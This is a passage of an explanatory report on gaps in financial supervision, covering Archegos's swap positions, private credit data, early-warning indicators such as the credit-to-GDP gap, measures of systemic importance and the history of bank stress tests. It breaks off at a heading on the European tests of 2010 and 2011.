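Archegos Capital Management tested the new system in March 2021. It had begun as a hedge fund, Tiger Asia, which settled an insider-trading case in 2012, then returned its outside investors' money and became a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth. According to ESMA, the firm's assets grew from about $500 million to almost $10 billion by the end of 2020.

Archegos used total return swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies, mostly in technology. In these swaps, the bank buys the shares, and the client receives any gain and pays any loss on them. The client puts down only a deposit, called the initial margin, so if the deposit is 20%, a client with $100 million can bet on $500 million of shares. Archegos's positions reached about six times its capital.

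It spread these swaps over several banks. Suppose a client has 100 in capital and arranges swaps on 100 of the same shares with each of six banks. Each bank sees only a position equal to the client's capital, but the total is 600, so a 17% fall in the shares wipes the client out. All the banks then try to sell the shares at once, which pushes the price down further. A bank can demand a larger deposit for a concentrated position, but it cannot set the right amount without knowing about the client's similar positions at other banks.

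American supervisors could not see the whole position either, for three reasons. Hedge funds had to file confidential reports on their strategies and borrowing, but family offices were exempt. Investors had to disclose a holding of more than 5% of a company's shares, but swaps did not count towards the 5%. Swaps on single shares did not have to be reported to a repository until November 2021, more than seven months too late.

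On 22 March 2021 one of the shares fell by almost 7%, and others followed. Archegos could not pay what it owed the banks and defaulted on 26 March, when two of the shares lost more than 27% in a day. The banks lost over $10 billion in total, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at Nomura. The wider system was not in danger, because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital.

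European supervisors were better placed, because EU banks had to report their swaps with Archegos. ESMA later found in these records that Archegos's positions with banks in the European Economic Area had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March. Its position in one share reached 35 times the level of the previous August. A week before the default, that position was almost twice the share's average daily trading volume.

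British banks had handled most of the Archegos business recorded in the EU system, but they stopped reporting to it at the end of 2020. Archegos therefore appeared to shrink in the EU's records just before its fastest expansion. The trade publication *Risk.net* concluded in *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* that spotting such a case requires access to derivatives data across borders.

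Supervisors can use these data to monitor borrowing and concentration, as ESMA concluded, but ESMA published its analysis 14 months after the default, when it already knew which client to look for. Picking out such a client from all the others before it fails is much harder. Part of the evidence about Archegos was in an official database while the danger was growing, much as household debt was in the published statistics before 2008.

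### Private credit in 2026

The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (May 2026) shows how much data is still missing. It defines private credit as direct lending by non-banks to medium-sized companies on privately negotiated terms. The market had reached an estimated $1.5 to $2 trillion by the end of 2024, about half of it in the United States. It has never gone through a long recession at near that size.

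The FSB's members could identify about $220 billion in drawn and undrawn credit lines from banks to private credit funds. Commercial data suggested more than twice as much. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports the FSB's reassuring comparison that the exposure is less than 0.5% of banks' total assets. Like Kroszner's figure, that percentage does not show who would take the losses. The FSB was more careful than Kroszner, because it also compared the lending with banks' capital, found it small by that measure too, and listed the indirect links that the estimate leaves out.

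Those links can be hard to see until a borrower fails. In late 2025 two American companies, First Brands and Tricolor, went bankrupt. Some banks turned out to have lent to the companies directly, to private credit funds that had lent to them, and to other investors with a stake in them. The creditors came from 11 jurisdictions. Fraud seems to have played some part, and off-balance-sheet borrowing had made it hard for any single lender to work out how much the companies owed. Markets absorbed the losses without much trouble.

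The European Union already collects detailed reports from investment funds, but the reports have no category for private credit, so private credit funds usually end up in a residual one. A fund names only its five largest instruments. Many of the loans have no standard identifier, so an authority cannot add up what one company has borrowed from several funds. If a fund invests through another fund, its report doesn't show what the second fund holds. The European Central Bank doesn't have access to these reports and uses data from PitchBook, a commercial provider. In the United States, authorities have a breakdown of bank lending to private credit funds by type of loan, but restrictions prevented them from sharing it with the FSB.

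The FSB proposed core measures, including the funds' borrowing, banks' lending to them, their concentration in a few industries and their borrowers' default rates. Its members still have to agree on how to calculate these measures. The FSB (2026) encouraged authorities to close the data gaps and harmonise their definitions.

### Reporting duties and legal categories

The blind spots before 2008, at Archegos and in private credit all arose because reporting rules usually apply to a legal category, and the same risk can exist outside it. The category might be banks, hedge funds or shareholders with more than 5% of a company. Off-balance-sheet vehicles held mortgage securities but did not count as part of the bank. Archegos invested like a hedge fund but did not have to report like one. Private credit grew partly because stricter rules after the crisis changed what banks were willing to lend,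 although borrowers also wanted faster and more flexible loans. Regulation can therefore push risk towards firms that report less, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

Supervisors will always be behind if each new kind of firm is added to the list only after it has caused losses. The European rules on derivatives avoid part of this problem by attaching the reporting duty to the contract, so the banks had to report their swaps with Archegos whatever kind of firm it was. The closest equivalent for AI would be to ask the suppliers of widely used models which organisations depend on them, instead of surveying only the industries that already have a regulator. Some authority would still have to be able to combine the reports and have staff who looked at them before anything went wrong.

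## Early-warning indicators of financial crises

An early-warning indicator is a measured quantity that tends to move before a crisis, paired with a threshold above which officials should worry. Figures for American household debt were public in 2005, but nobody had agreed what level was too high. When officials set a threshold in advance, they can still dismiss a reading above it, but they have to give a reason.

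### Missed crises and false alarms

To build an indicator, an economist chooses a variable, a threshold and a horizon. When the variable, such as lending growth, rises above the threshold, the indicator gives a signal. The signal counts as correct if a crisis begins within the horizon, which is often three years because nobody can predict the exact date. The economist then goes through past cases and counts the missed crises, which came without a signal, and the false alarms, which were signals without a crisis.

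Suppose ten countries had these values of some indicator in the same year:

| Country | Indicator | Crisis within three years? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | yes |
| B | 9 | no |
| C | 8 | yes |
| D | 7 | yes |
| E | 4 | no |
| F | 3 | no |
| G | 1 | no |
| H | 0 | no |
| I | −2 | yes |
| J | −5 | no |

With a threshold of 6, the indicator catches three of the four crises and gives a false alarm in one of the six calm countries. The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm countries with a false alarm divided by the share of crises caught, here 1/6 divided by 3/4, or 0.22. A lower ratio is better, and random signals would have a ratio of about 1.

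| Threshold | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

A threshold of 10 has a perfect ratio but misses three out of four crises, so a low ratio alone is a poor goal. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than an unnecessary precaution.

The ratio also does not show what share of the signals are false. If there were 60 calm countries instead of six, and one in six still gave a false alarm, the ratio would still be 0.22, but there would be ten false alarms for three correct signals. Crises are rare, so real samples are closer to this second example.

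Economists can also compare indicators without fixing a threshold by using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis case has a higher indicator value than a randomly chosen calm one. The table has 24 such pairs, and the crisis country has the higher value in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.71. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

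### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap has the most official standing of these indicators. It measures how far the ratio of private credit to national output is above or below its long-run trend. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe showed in 2002 that the gap tended to be high before banking crises. After 2008, bank supervisors made it the common starting point for setting the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks must hold when credit is growing fast and may use in bad times. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation in three steps.

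The authority first calculates credit as a percentage of annual output. Credit means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, whether from banks, bond investors or foreigners. The definition is broad because banks can suffer from a credit boom even if others did most of the lending, and because counting only bank loans would give banks a reason to move lending elsewhere. The committee left out government debt, which tends to fall in good times and would make the signal less clear. It also left out lending between financial firms, although it recognised that rapid growth in such lending can spread losses.

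The second step is to estimate the trend, because in many countries credit grows faster than output for decades as the financial system develops. The committee uses the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method of drawing a smooth line through a series. If y is the credit-to-GDP ratio in each quarter t and τ is the trend, the filter picks the values of τ that make this sum as small as possible:

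Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The left-hand part grows when the trend strays from the data, and the right-hand part grows when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily bending counts. If λ is zero, the trend copies the data, and if λ is very large, the trend is a straight line.

Economists who study ordinary business cycles with quarterly data set λ at 1,600. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and a rule of thumb multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio. This gives 1,600 × 256, or about 410,000, which the committee rounded to 400,000. The resulting trend changes very slowly, so a boom lasting several years shows up as a gap instead of being absorbed into it.

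The filter is one-sided, so the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. The authority reruns the filter every three months and keeps only the last point of the trend. This makes tests on past data fairer, because a trend for the end of 1988 contains nothing from 1989, even if somebody calculates it twenty years later.

In the last step, the authority turns the gap into a suggested buffer. The buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 or more. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the safer ones counted at less than their full value.) In between, it rises in a straight line:

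buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of 400 billion, that is 5 billion in extra capital. The committee wanted the gap to cross the lower threshold two or three years before a crisis, since banks may need a year to raise the money, but to stay below it in normal times. It set the upper threshold so that the buffer would have been at its maximum before the largest past crises.

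The committee's figures for Britain show how this would have worked. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | 102.8 | 110.1 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 2003 Q4 | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
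| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before Northern Rock lost its funding. In the first quarter of 2007 it stood at 10.3, enough for the maximum buffer, and that April the Bank of England called the financial system "highly resilient". But these figures slightly overstate how well the rule would have worked, because figures for a quarter come out after it ends and banks get up to a year to comply. By September 2007, British banks would probably have had to hold a buffer of between 1.3% and 2.4%.

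The 2009 figure illustrates a different weakness. The ratio kept rising after the crash, partly because output was falling, so an authority that followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the gap is the best guide for building up capital, but that credit spreads (the extra interest risky borrowers pay) better indicate when to release it. The committee therefore treats the gap as a starting point and expects authorities to use judgement.

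The committee preferred the gap to several alternatives after comparing how each had moved around past crises. House and share prices rise before a crisis but often start falling well ahead of it, so a buffer tied to them would shrink too soon. Low loan losses do not distinguish a healthy expansion from a reckless one. High bank profits would have been a good warning sign in the United States and Britain before 2007, but a poor one in most other cases.

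### The record before and after 2008

Many indicators fit the past well because their designers chose the variable and threshold to fit it. A fairer test is to set the thresholds using data from one period and apply them to a later one. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Drehmann (2009) did this for 18 rich countries, setting thresholds on data from 1980 to 2003 and testing them on data from 2004 to 2008.

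Their indicator combined the credit gap with similar gaps for asset prices. It gave a signal when credit was far above trend and either property or share prices were too. They reasoned that a fall in prices does most harm where people have borrowed heavily. They used annual data with a λ of 1,600, which also produces a stiff trend at that frequency.

The earlier period contained 13 crises. When Borio and Drehmann chose thresholds only to minimize the noise-to-signal ratio, the indicator caught one of them. They therefore required it to catch at least two-thirds. The best thresholds were then 6 percentage points for credit, 25% for property and 60% for shares. With these, the indicator caught nine crises up to three years ahead and gave false alarms in 4% of calm years, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.06.

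Borio and Drehmann took ratios between 0.06 and 0.14 to mean that one to three signals in every twenty were wrong. This understates the errors, because the ratio does not measure the share of signals that were false. Eighteen countries over 24 years give at most 432 country-years, of which roughly 350 were calm. False alarms in 4% of the calm years come to about 14. Even if all nine crises had come after three years of signals, about a third of the signals would have been false. But some of the false signals were just early, and a crisis followed after four or five years.

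The same thresholds did much worse on the new data. By January 2009, several large banks had failed or needed government capital in seven of the countries. Of those seven, the indicator had flagged only the United States, and even that depended on the choice of house price index. An index of ten large American cities was more than 25% above trend as early as 2004, while a steadier national index peaked at nearly 16% above trend in 2005.

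With the lowest thresholds that Borio and Drehmann considered reasonable (4 points for credit, 15% for property and 40% for shares), the indicator gave warning of four of the seven crises. But it also gave false alarms in 35% of calm years, and the ratio rose to 0.62. A version that used share prices without property prices, which had done very well on the older crises, gave no warning. Share prices had peaked around 2000 and property prices around 2006, a longer gap than in earlier booms.

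Borio and Drehmann called the results encouraging but far from perfect. That seems fair for the United States, where the crisis began, but somewhat generous for the other countries. Seven crises are too few to settle the matter, since predicting one more would have raised the success rate by 14 percentage points.

Germany was among the countries the indicator missed. Its credit gap averaged −11 in the year before its crisis, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Germany had had no credit boom, and its banks lost money on foreign assets. A gap calculated separately for each country cannot capture that foreign exposure. Borio and Drehmann suggested weighting each country's signal by how much a banking system has lent there. If German banks held a quarter of their assets in countries with a signal and the rest in countries without one, their index would be 0.25. The idea is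 sensible, but Borio and Drehmann had too little international data to determine what index level should trigger a warning.

False alarms are also harder to identify than they appear from the simple count. Australia's gap averaged 17 in 2007, well above the American one, but its banks had only mild strains. Spain's gap was 42, but it had no full banking crisis in 2008, so a strict three-year test would have counted the signal as false. In 2012, however, the Spanish government had to ask other European countries for money to rescue its banks.

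### Objections to the gap

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) answers the main criticisms of the credit-to-GDP gap as an indicator. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, were not neutral, because they had helped to develop the indicator, but they tested several of the objections on data.

The most common objection is that estimates of the gap get revised. The filter estimates the end of a trend poorly because later data are not yet available. When they arrive, the trend for past quarters shifts, sometimes by a lot, and a gap that looked dangerous may turn out to have been small. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl argued in 2011 that this makes the gap an unreliable guide for setting buffers.

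Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied that officials need a number that predicts crises, whether or not it matches the trend historians will later calculate. They compared the one-sided gap with a version that also uses later data, which no official could have had at the time. The version with later data predicted crises better only in the last year before they began. The one-sided gap did much better at the longer horizons that matter for raising capital.

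This answers the objection if the question is whether the gap predicts crises on average, but it helps less with deciding what to do in one country this quarter. Quast (2022) used simulations and data for 43 countries and found that the revisions are not limited to the end of the series, where the problem is well known. The estimates never settle, because each new quarter of data revises the trend for earlier periods. An official therefore cannot safely compare today's gap with the one before the last boom, and the suggested buffer can be wrong by enough to matter.

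The gap can also mislead after a bust. Output falls faster than people repay their debts, so the ratio of credit to output jumps and the gap gives a false alarm during a recession. According to Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, dividing credit by a five-year average of output reduces such false alarms but makes the gap somewhat worse at predicting crises overall.

After a boom, the gap can understate the risk. The boom raises the trend, which then takes many years to come down, so credit can grow a lot in a new boom before it exceeds the trend. Karagedikli and Rummel (2020), in *Weighing up the Credit-to-GDP gap*, showed that the filter gives high weights to past observations. The British figures suggest the same problem. Britain had a credit boom before its banking troubles of the early 1990s, with a gap of around 19 points. From 1999 to the end of 2003, its credit-to-GDP ratio rose by more than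 17 points, but the gap never became positive.

A change in how statisticians compile the data can have a similar effect. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated a 10-point jump in the ratio, of the kind that a new method caused in Japan's figures in 1998, and found that the distortion took more than twenty years to disappear. They recommend correcting for such breaks and having at least ten years of data before relying on the gap.

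With a more flexible trend, old booms would affect the gap for less time. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* tested different values of λ on almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best one was much lower than previously suggested, a result that the 2008 crisis did not drive. But a more flexible trend also absorbs a long boom more quickly, and even the stiff trend has this problem. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that the Dutch gap gave a signal from 1998 to 2004 and then stopped, four years before the Dutch crisis. The Basel Committee's figures, based on a different credit series, show a Dutch gap of almost 20 in the year before that crisis, so an official could have reached the opposite conclusion by choosing a different official series.

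Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected that the gap tends to rise when growth is weak, so a buffer tied to it would make recessions worse. Across 53 countries, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found a negative correlation between the gap and growth, but it was only −0.08 and disappeared when they excluded crises and periods in which the gap was too low to require a buffer. They also argued that the buffer exists to protect banks from the financial cycle, which is longer than the business cycle, rather than to stabilize growth.

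Their strongest evidence is a comparison of six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The credit gap had the highest AUC from five to two years before a crisis. The debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, did better closer to the crisis. Both did better than growth in credit, house prices or output, and better than banks' dependence on funding other than ordinary deposits. The credit gap was less accurate in emerging economies than in rich ones, though the emerging-economy sample included at most ten crises.

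Drehmann and Tsatsaronis acknowledged that combinations of indicators can predict crises better than the credit-to-GDP gap alone, and the Bank of England adopted a list of 18 indicators. The argument for one common number is that every country can calculate it and everyone can see when an authority departs from it. A long list of indicators gives a fuller picture but makes it easier to find a reassuring one.

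### The IMF's Vulnerability Exercise

The IMF had its own early-warning system before the crisis. In 2001, after a series of crises in emerging markets, it began the Vulnerability Exercise, in which several departments jointly assessed which of these countries were most at risk. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the round based on data from September 2007 gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme. The ratings also led staff to give those countries stronger warnings. An exercise that flagged every country would have caught them all too, so a good result also requires few false alarms. The IMF did much worse with rich countries.

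The exercise excluded rich countries, although several had recently suffered serious financial crises. Some senior staff and members of the Executive Board had proposed including them as early as 2003–04. The evaluators could not fully establish why this did not happen, but some senior staff told them that informing the governments concerned would have been uncomfortable.

The IMF started a version for rich countries in 2009. Its staff then ran the new method on data available in 2006, and the method rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007.

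The IMF Independent Evaluation Office cautioned that the staff had developed the method with hindsight. By 2009 they knew which countries had failed and roughly why. Someone who remembers how large Iceland's banks had become will probably include a measure of bank size, and will set the threshold low enough to flag Iceland. The 2006 data therefore helped shape the method and could not test it independently. The result shows that the relevant figures existed in 2006, but not that an exercise designed in 2004, by people who thought modern banks had spread their risks safely, would have included them.

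The Basel Committee's thresholds of 2 and 10 have the same weakness, because the committee chose them in 2010 using a sample that included the recent crises. Borio and Drehmann's test is more informative because they set their thresholds using older data, though even their decision to add property prices came after a property bust.

The IMF has since rebuilt the exercise. *How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how it grew from 43 countries to 158 and replaced separate methods for rich, emerging and poor countries with more consistent ones. Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues compared several types of model on data that had not been used to build them. Random forests performed best in most cases, and the older method of simple thresholds performed best in others. A random forest is a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees and averages their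 results. Each tree sorts countries by a series of questions, such as whether credit has grown by more than some amount, so the model can find combinations of conditions that are dangerous together but not separately.

A country team then adjusts the model's result using what it knows about the country. Wiseman and colleagues state that no such model can predict a crisis that arises or spreads in a new way. This would be a serious limit for monitoring reliance on AI, where there are no past crises to learn from.

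### How predictable are crises?

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) examines how likely a crisis is once the warning signs are present. Its data, which Greenwood (2024) describes, cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. The paper measures three-year growth in credit and asset prices, separately for businesses and households, without needing to estimate a trend.

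When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly, the probability of a financial crisis beginning within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. VoxEU's *Predictable financial crises*, a column on the research, calls these periods of rapid growth the "R-zone", for red zone. For households, the R-zone meant credit growth in the top fifth of the historical range and house price growth in the top third, and the probability of a crisis was 37%.

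These results count against the view, popular after 2008, that crises strike without warning. But if the probability of a crisis within three years is 40%, an official who acts on every such warning will be wrong more often than right. Acting can still be worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent damage of 5 if a crisis came. At a probability of 40%, it prevents damage of 2 on average, twice its cost, but at 7% it prevents only 0.35 and is not worth taking.

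Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should "lean against the wind" of credit booms, that is, restrain them early. This is difficult because the cost of restraint is visible at once, while nobody can point to a crisis that it prevented. If restraint works, the indicator will also seem less accurate, because high readings will no longer lead to crises.

### Measuring common exposure

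All of these indicators measure the build-up of risk over time. They do not show which banks would fail together or whose failure would do the most harm, so economists and supervisors have developed separate measures for that.

CoVaR, which the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed, starts from value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, such as in one week out of twenty. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system, given that one particular bank is in distress. The figure of interest is the difference that the bank's distress makes:

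ΔCoVaR = the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − the system's value at risk when the bank is in its usual state

If the system's value at risk is 3% in Bank A's typical weeks and 8% in its worst weeks, Bank A's ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. A smaller or more isolated bank might have a ΔCoVaR close to zero even if it is riskier on its own.

Bank A can have a high ΔCoVaR without causing the system's losses. If it and its competitors all hold the same mortgage securities, they will fall together even if Bank A has lent the others nothing. This is still useful to supervisors, who want to find groups of banks with common exposures. A bigger problem is that economists usually estimate CoVaR from market prices. A long boom provides few bad weeks to learn from, and prices may reflect the prevailing optimism. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore also tried to predict a bank's future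 ΔCoVaR from slower-moving features such as its size, its borrowing and its dependence on short-term funding.

Supervisors use a simpler score to decide which banks are systemically important for the whole world. The Basel Committee compares large banks in five categories, each with a weight of one-fifth:

- size
- links with other financial firms
- how hard it would be for others to replace the bank's services, such as payments
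- complexity
- business across borders

A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all banks in the sample. If a bank has 4% of the total for size, 3% for links, 2% for services that are hard to replace, 5% for complexity and 1% for cross-border business, its average is 3%, or 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Banks that score 130 or more count as globally systemic and must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets and rising with the score. For a bank that scores 300, the extra capital is 1.5% of risk-weighted assets.

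The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely that failure is, which supervisors assess separately. It also leaves out whether banks hold the same assets, so it measures the importance of single banks better than their common exposure. Because it is based on each bank's share of the total, it cannot show that the whole system is becoming more dangerous. If every bank doubled its balance sheet and its links with the others, all the scores would stay the same. Similarly, a score for AI suppliers based on market shares could identify the supplier whose failure would do the most damage, but it would not rise if every organisation came to rely twice as heavily on its existing supplier.

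## Stress tests of banks before and after 2008

Early-warning indicators can show that a crisis has become more likely, but not which banks would survive it. Supervisors assess that with stress tests, which calculate what a severe but plausible shock would do to a bank or to the whole system. Before the 2008 crisis, the results were mostly reassuring. IMF staff cited them as evidence that Iceland's banking system was resilient, two months before its three largest banks failed. Since then, several countries have made stress tests a main part of bank supervision, and in the United States the results help determine how much capital each large bank must hold.

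### One test, step by step

A test has five steps: a scenario, a model of losses, the effect on capital, a pass mark and a consequence. Take a bank with assets of 1,000, debts of 920 and capital of 80, so that its capital is 8% of its assets. (Real tests usually divide capital by risk-weighted assets, but the logic is the same.)

The scenario is a two-year recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and bond prices fall by 5%. The loss model estimates the resulting losses on each kind of asset, usually based on how many borrowers defaulted in past recessions.

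| Asset | Amount | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 600 | 3% | 18 |
| Business loans | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Bonds | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 44 |

The bank also earns 20 during the two years, so its capital falls by 24, to 56. Its assets are now 976, so its capital ratio is 5.7%. The bank passes if the pass mark is 5%, but if it is 6%, its capital is 2.6 too low, and the supervisor can make it raise that sum from investors or stop paying dividends.

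The result depends as much on the loss model as on the scenario. If the model estimates that the same recession would wipe out 6% of the mortgages instead of 3%, the ratio falls to 4.0% and the bank fails under either pass mark.

This calculation leaves out the effect of other banks. If every bank has had similar losses and its lenders have become nervous, each will want to get its ratio back up to 7%. With capital of 56, our bank can hold assets of only 800, so it has to sell 176 of its remaining 190 in bonds. The other banks sell the same bonds, and the price falls by another 10%. Our bank loses a further 19, whether it sells its bonds at the lower price or keeps them. Its capital is now 37, and even after it uses the proceeds to pay off debts, its ratio is only 4.6%. It had passed the test, but it fell below the 5% pass mark afterwards because the other banks, which had also passed, were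 selling the same bonds.

### Why the early tests reassured

In February 2009 Andrew Haldane, who was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, told a conference of stress testers that their methods had failed. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) gives three reasons.

One was what he called disaster myopia, the tendency to treat a rare event as less likely the longer ago it last happened. Banks had built their models on data from the exceptionally calm decade before 2007. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied about four times as much, and unemployment five times as much. Britain's bank supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, told banks to simulate a once-in-25-years recession. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst result was a 1.4% fall in output. In data going back to 1857, the average once-in-25-years result was a fall of 3.8%. A bank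 that followed the rule exactly could therefore prepare for a recession little more than a third as deep as it should have expected. In 2009 British output fell by more than 4%.

Relying on too short a period of data also affected prices. Haldane calculated that a firm selling insurance in mid-2007 against a halving of British share prices would have charged about a tenth of the right premium if it had used data from the calm decade. Value-at-risk models, which banks used to measure their everyday market risk, had the same weakness.

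Haldane's second reason was that banks ignored the links between firms. To know its own risk, a bank would have to know who owes it money and who owes money to those borrowers. It would also have to know which of its assets would fall together in a crisis, when assets that normally move separately often do. A 2005 survey had found that only a small minority of firms considered how several shocks at once would affect them. Haldane used CoVaR to estimate that the median risk of British banks was about 40% higher if other banks were in trouble too, and that for some banks it almost doubled.

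The third reason was incentives. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority asked a group of banks what stresses they tested for, and the banks described very mild ones. One banker explained that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management, because in such a shock they would lose their bonus and perhaps their job anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Haldane recalled that the other bankers stared at their shoes. Later, officials asked banks to calculate the effects of a recession like the one then under way, and some replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that stress testing had been "regulatory camouflage", which banks used to satisfy their regulators rather than to manage risk.

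The anecdote can't explain everything, because the Bank of England's own staff had no bonuses that depended on the outcome, and in July 2006 they still estimated that an extreme scenario would cost the major banks less than a year's profits. Haldane acknowledged that officials can be as short-sighted as bankers. Both groups were misled by data from a calm period and by the links missing from their stress tests.

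He proposed five changes. Authorities should help set the scenarios, all banks should run the same ones regularly, and the results should feed into further rounds that include the banks' reactions. Banks' senior managers should then have to explain how they would respond, and banks should publish the results. Governments have since adopted most of this plan but have done least about the further rounds.

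### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Haldane was mostly describing tests that banks ran on themselves. A test designed by a US regulator also failed, although it had legal force and had taken almost a decade to prepare. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies with a government mandate to buy or guarantee home loans. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages.

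A 1992 law required a new agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to use a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The test took effect in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag wrote that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in each of the 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

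In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%, but by the end of 2008 that ratio had risen to 16.

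Frame and colleagues then calculated the losses OFHEO would have estimated with better models. The companies had to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed, so the table shows when the estimated losses first exceeded that level.

| Model | Losses first exceed 0.45% | Estimated losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | third quarter of 2008 | 0.5% |
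| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | late 2007 | 3.7% |

The extra variables included credit scores, local unemployment and house prices by county. Adding them and re-estimating the model would have given a warning nearly a year earlier.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in Texas and its neighbours between 1984 and 1993, which fell by 11% from peak to trough. American prices actually fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for this, since nobody had seen such a fall across the whole country, and a test that no crisis could exceed would cost too much. They are more critical of the 2% rise in house prices over the scenario's first two and a half years. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so prices in the scenario rose just when a fall would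 have done the most damage. With the actual house prices and the best model, the shortfall would have appeared in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the companies failed.

Even this improved test would have found nothing wrong in 2005. It covered only the loans that the companies already had, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2002, Congress's audit office advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. The objection was reasonable, but excluding those loans meant that the test measured the existing danger without showing how it might grow. A test of what happens if an AI system fails today would have the same limit.

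OFHEO left the model unchanged partly because it was public. The law required the agency to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it, and Mark Kinsey, the agency's acting director, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". OFHEO printed every equation and parameter, so any important change would have meant another long round of rule-making. OFHEO was also politically weak. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, so the agency might not have tightened a secret model either.

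### The American test of 2009

By early 2009 investors no longer believed what American banks said about their own losses. The Treasury and the bank supervisors responded by testing the 19 largest banks at the same time. These banks held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists worked on the test (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*).

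The scenario was a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices. The results showed possible losses of up to $599 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* headline that beSpacific recorded. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. He says nine of them found private investors, the banks' share prices recovered, and the cost of insuring their debts against default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

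The test was believable partly because supervisors had examined the banks' data, challenged their assumptions, and published results for each bank, with more than half falling short. The Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Frame and colleagues call this promise critical, and Barr agrees that it played a big role. The calm afterwards is therefore not good evidence that the loss estimates were right, because investors had less need to trust them once they knew the Treasury would cover a shortfall.

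### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

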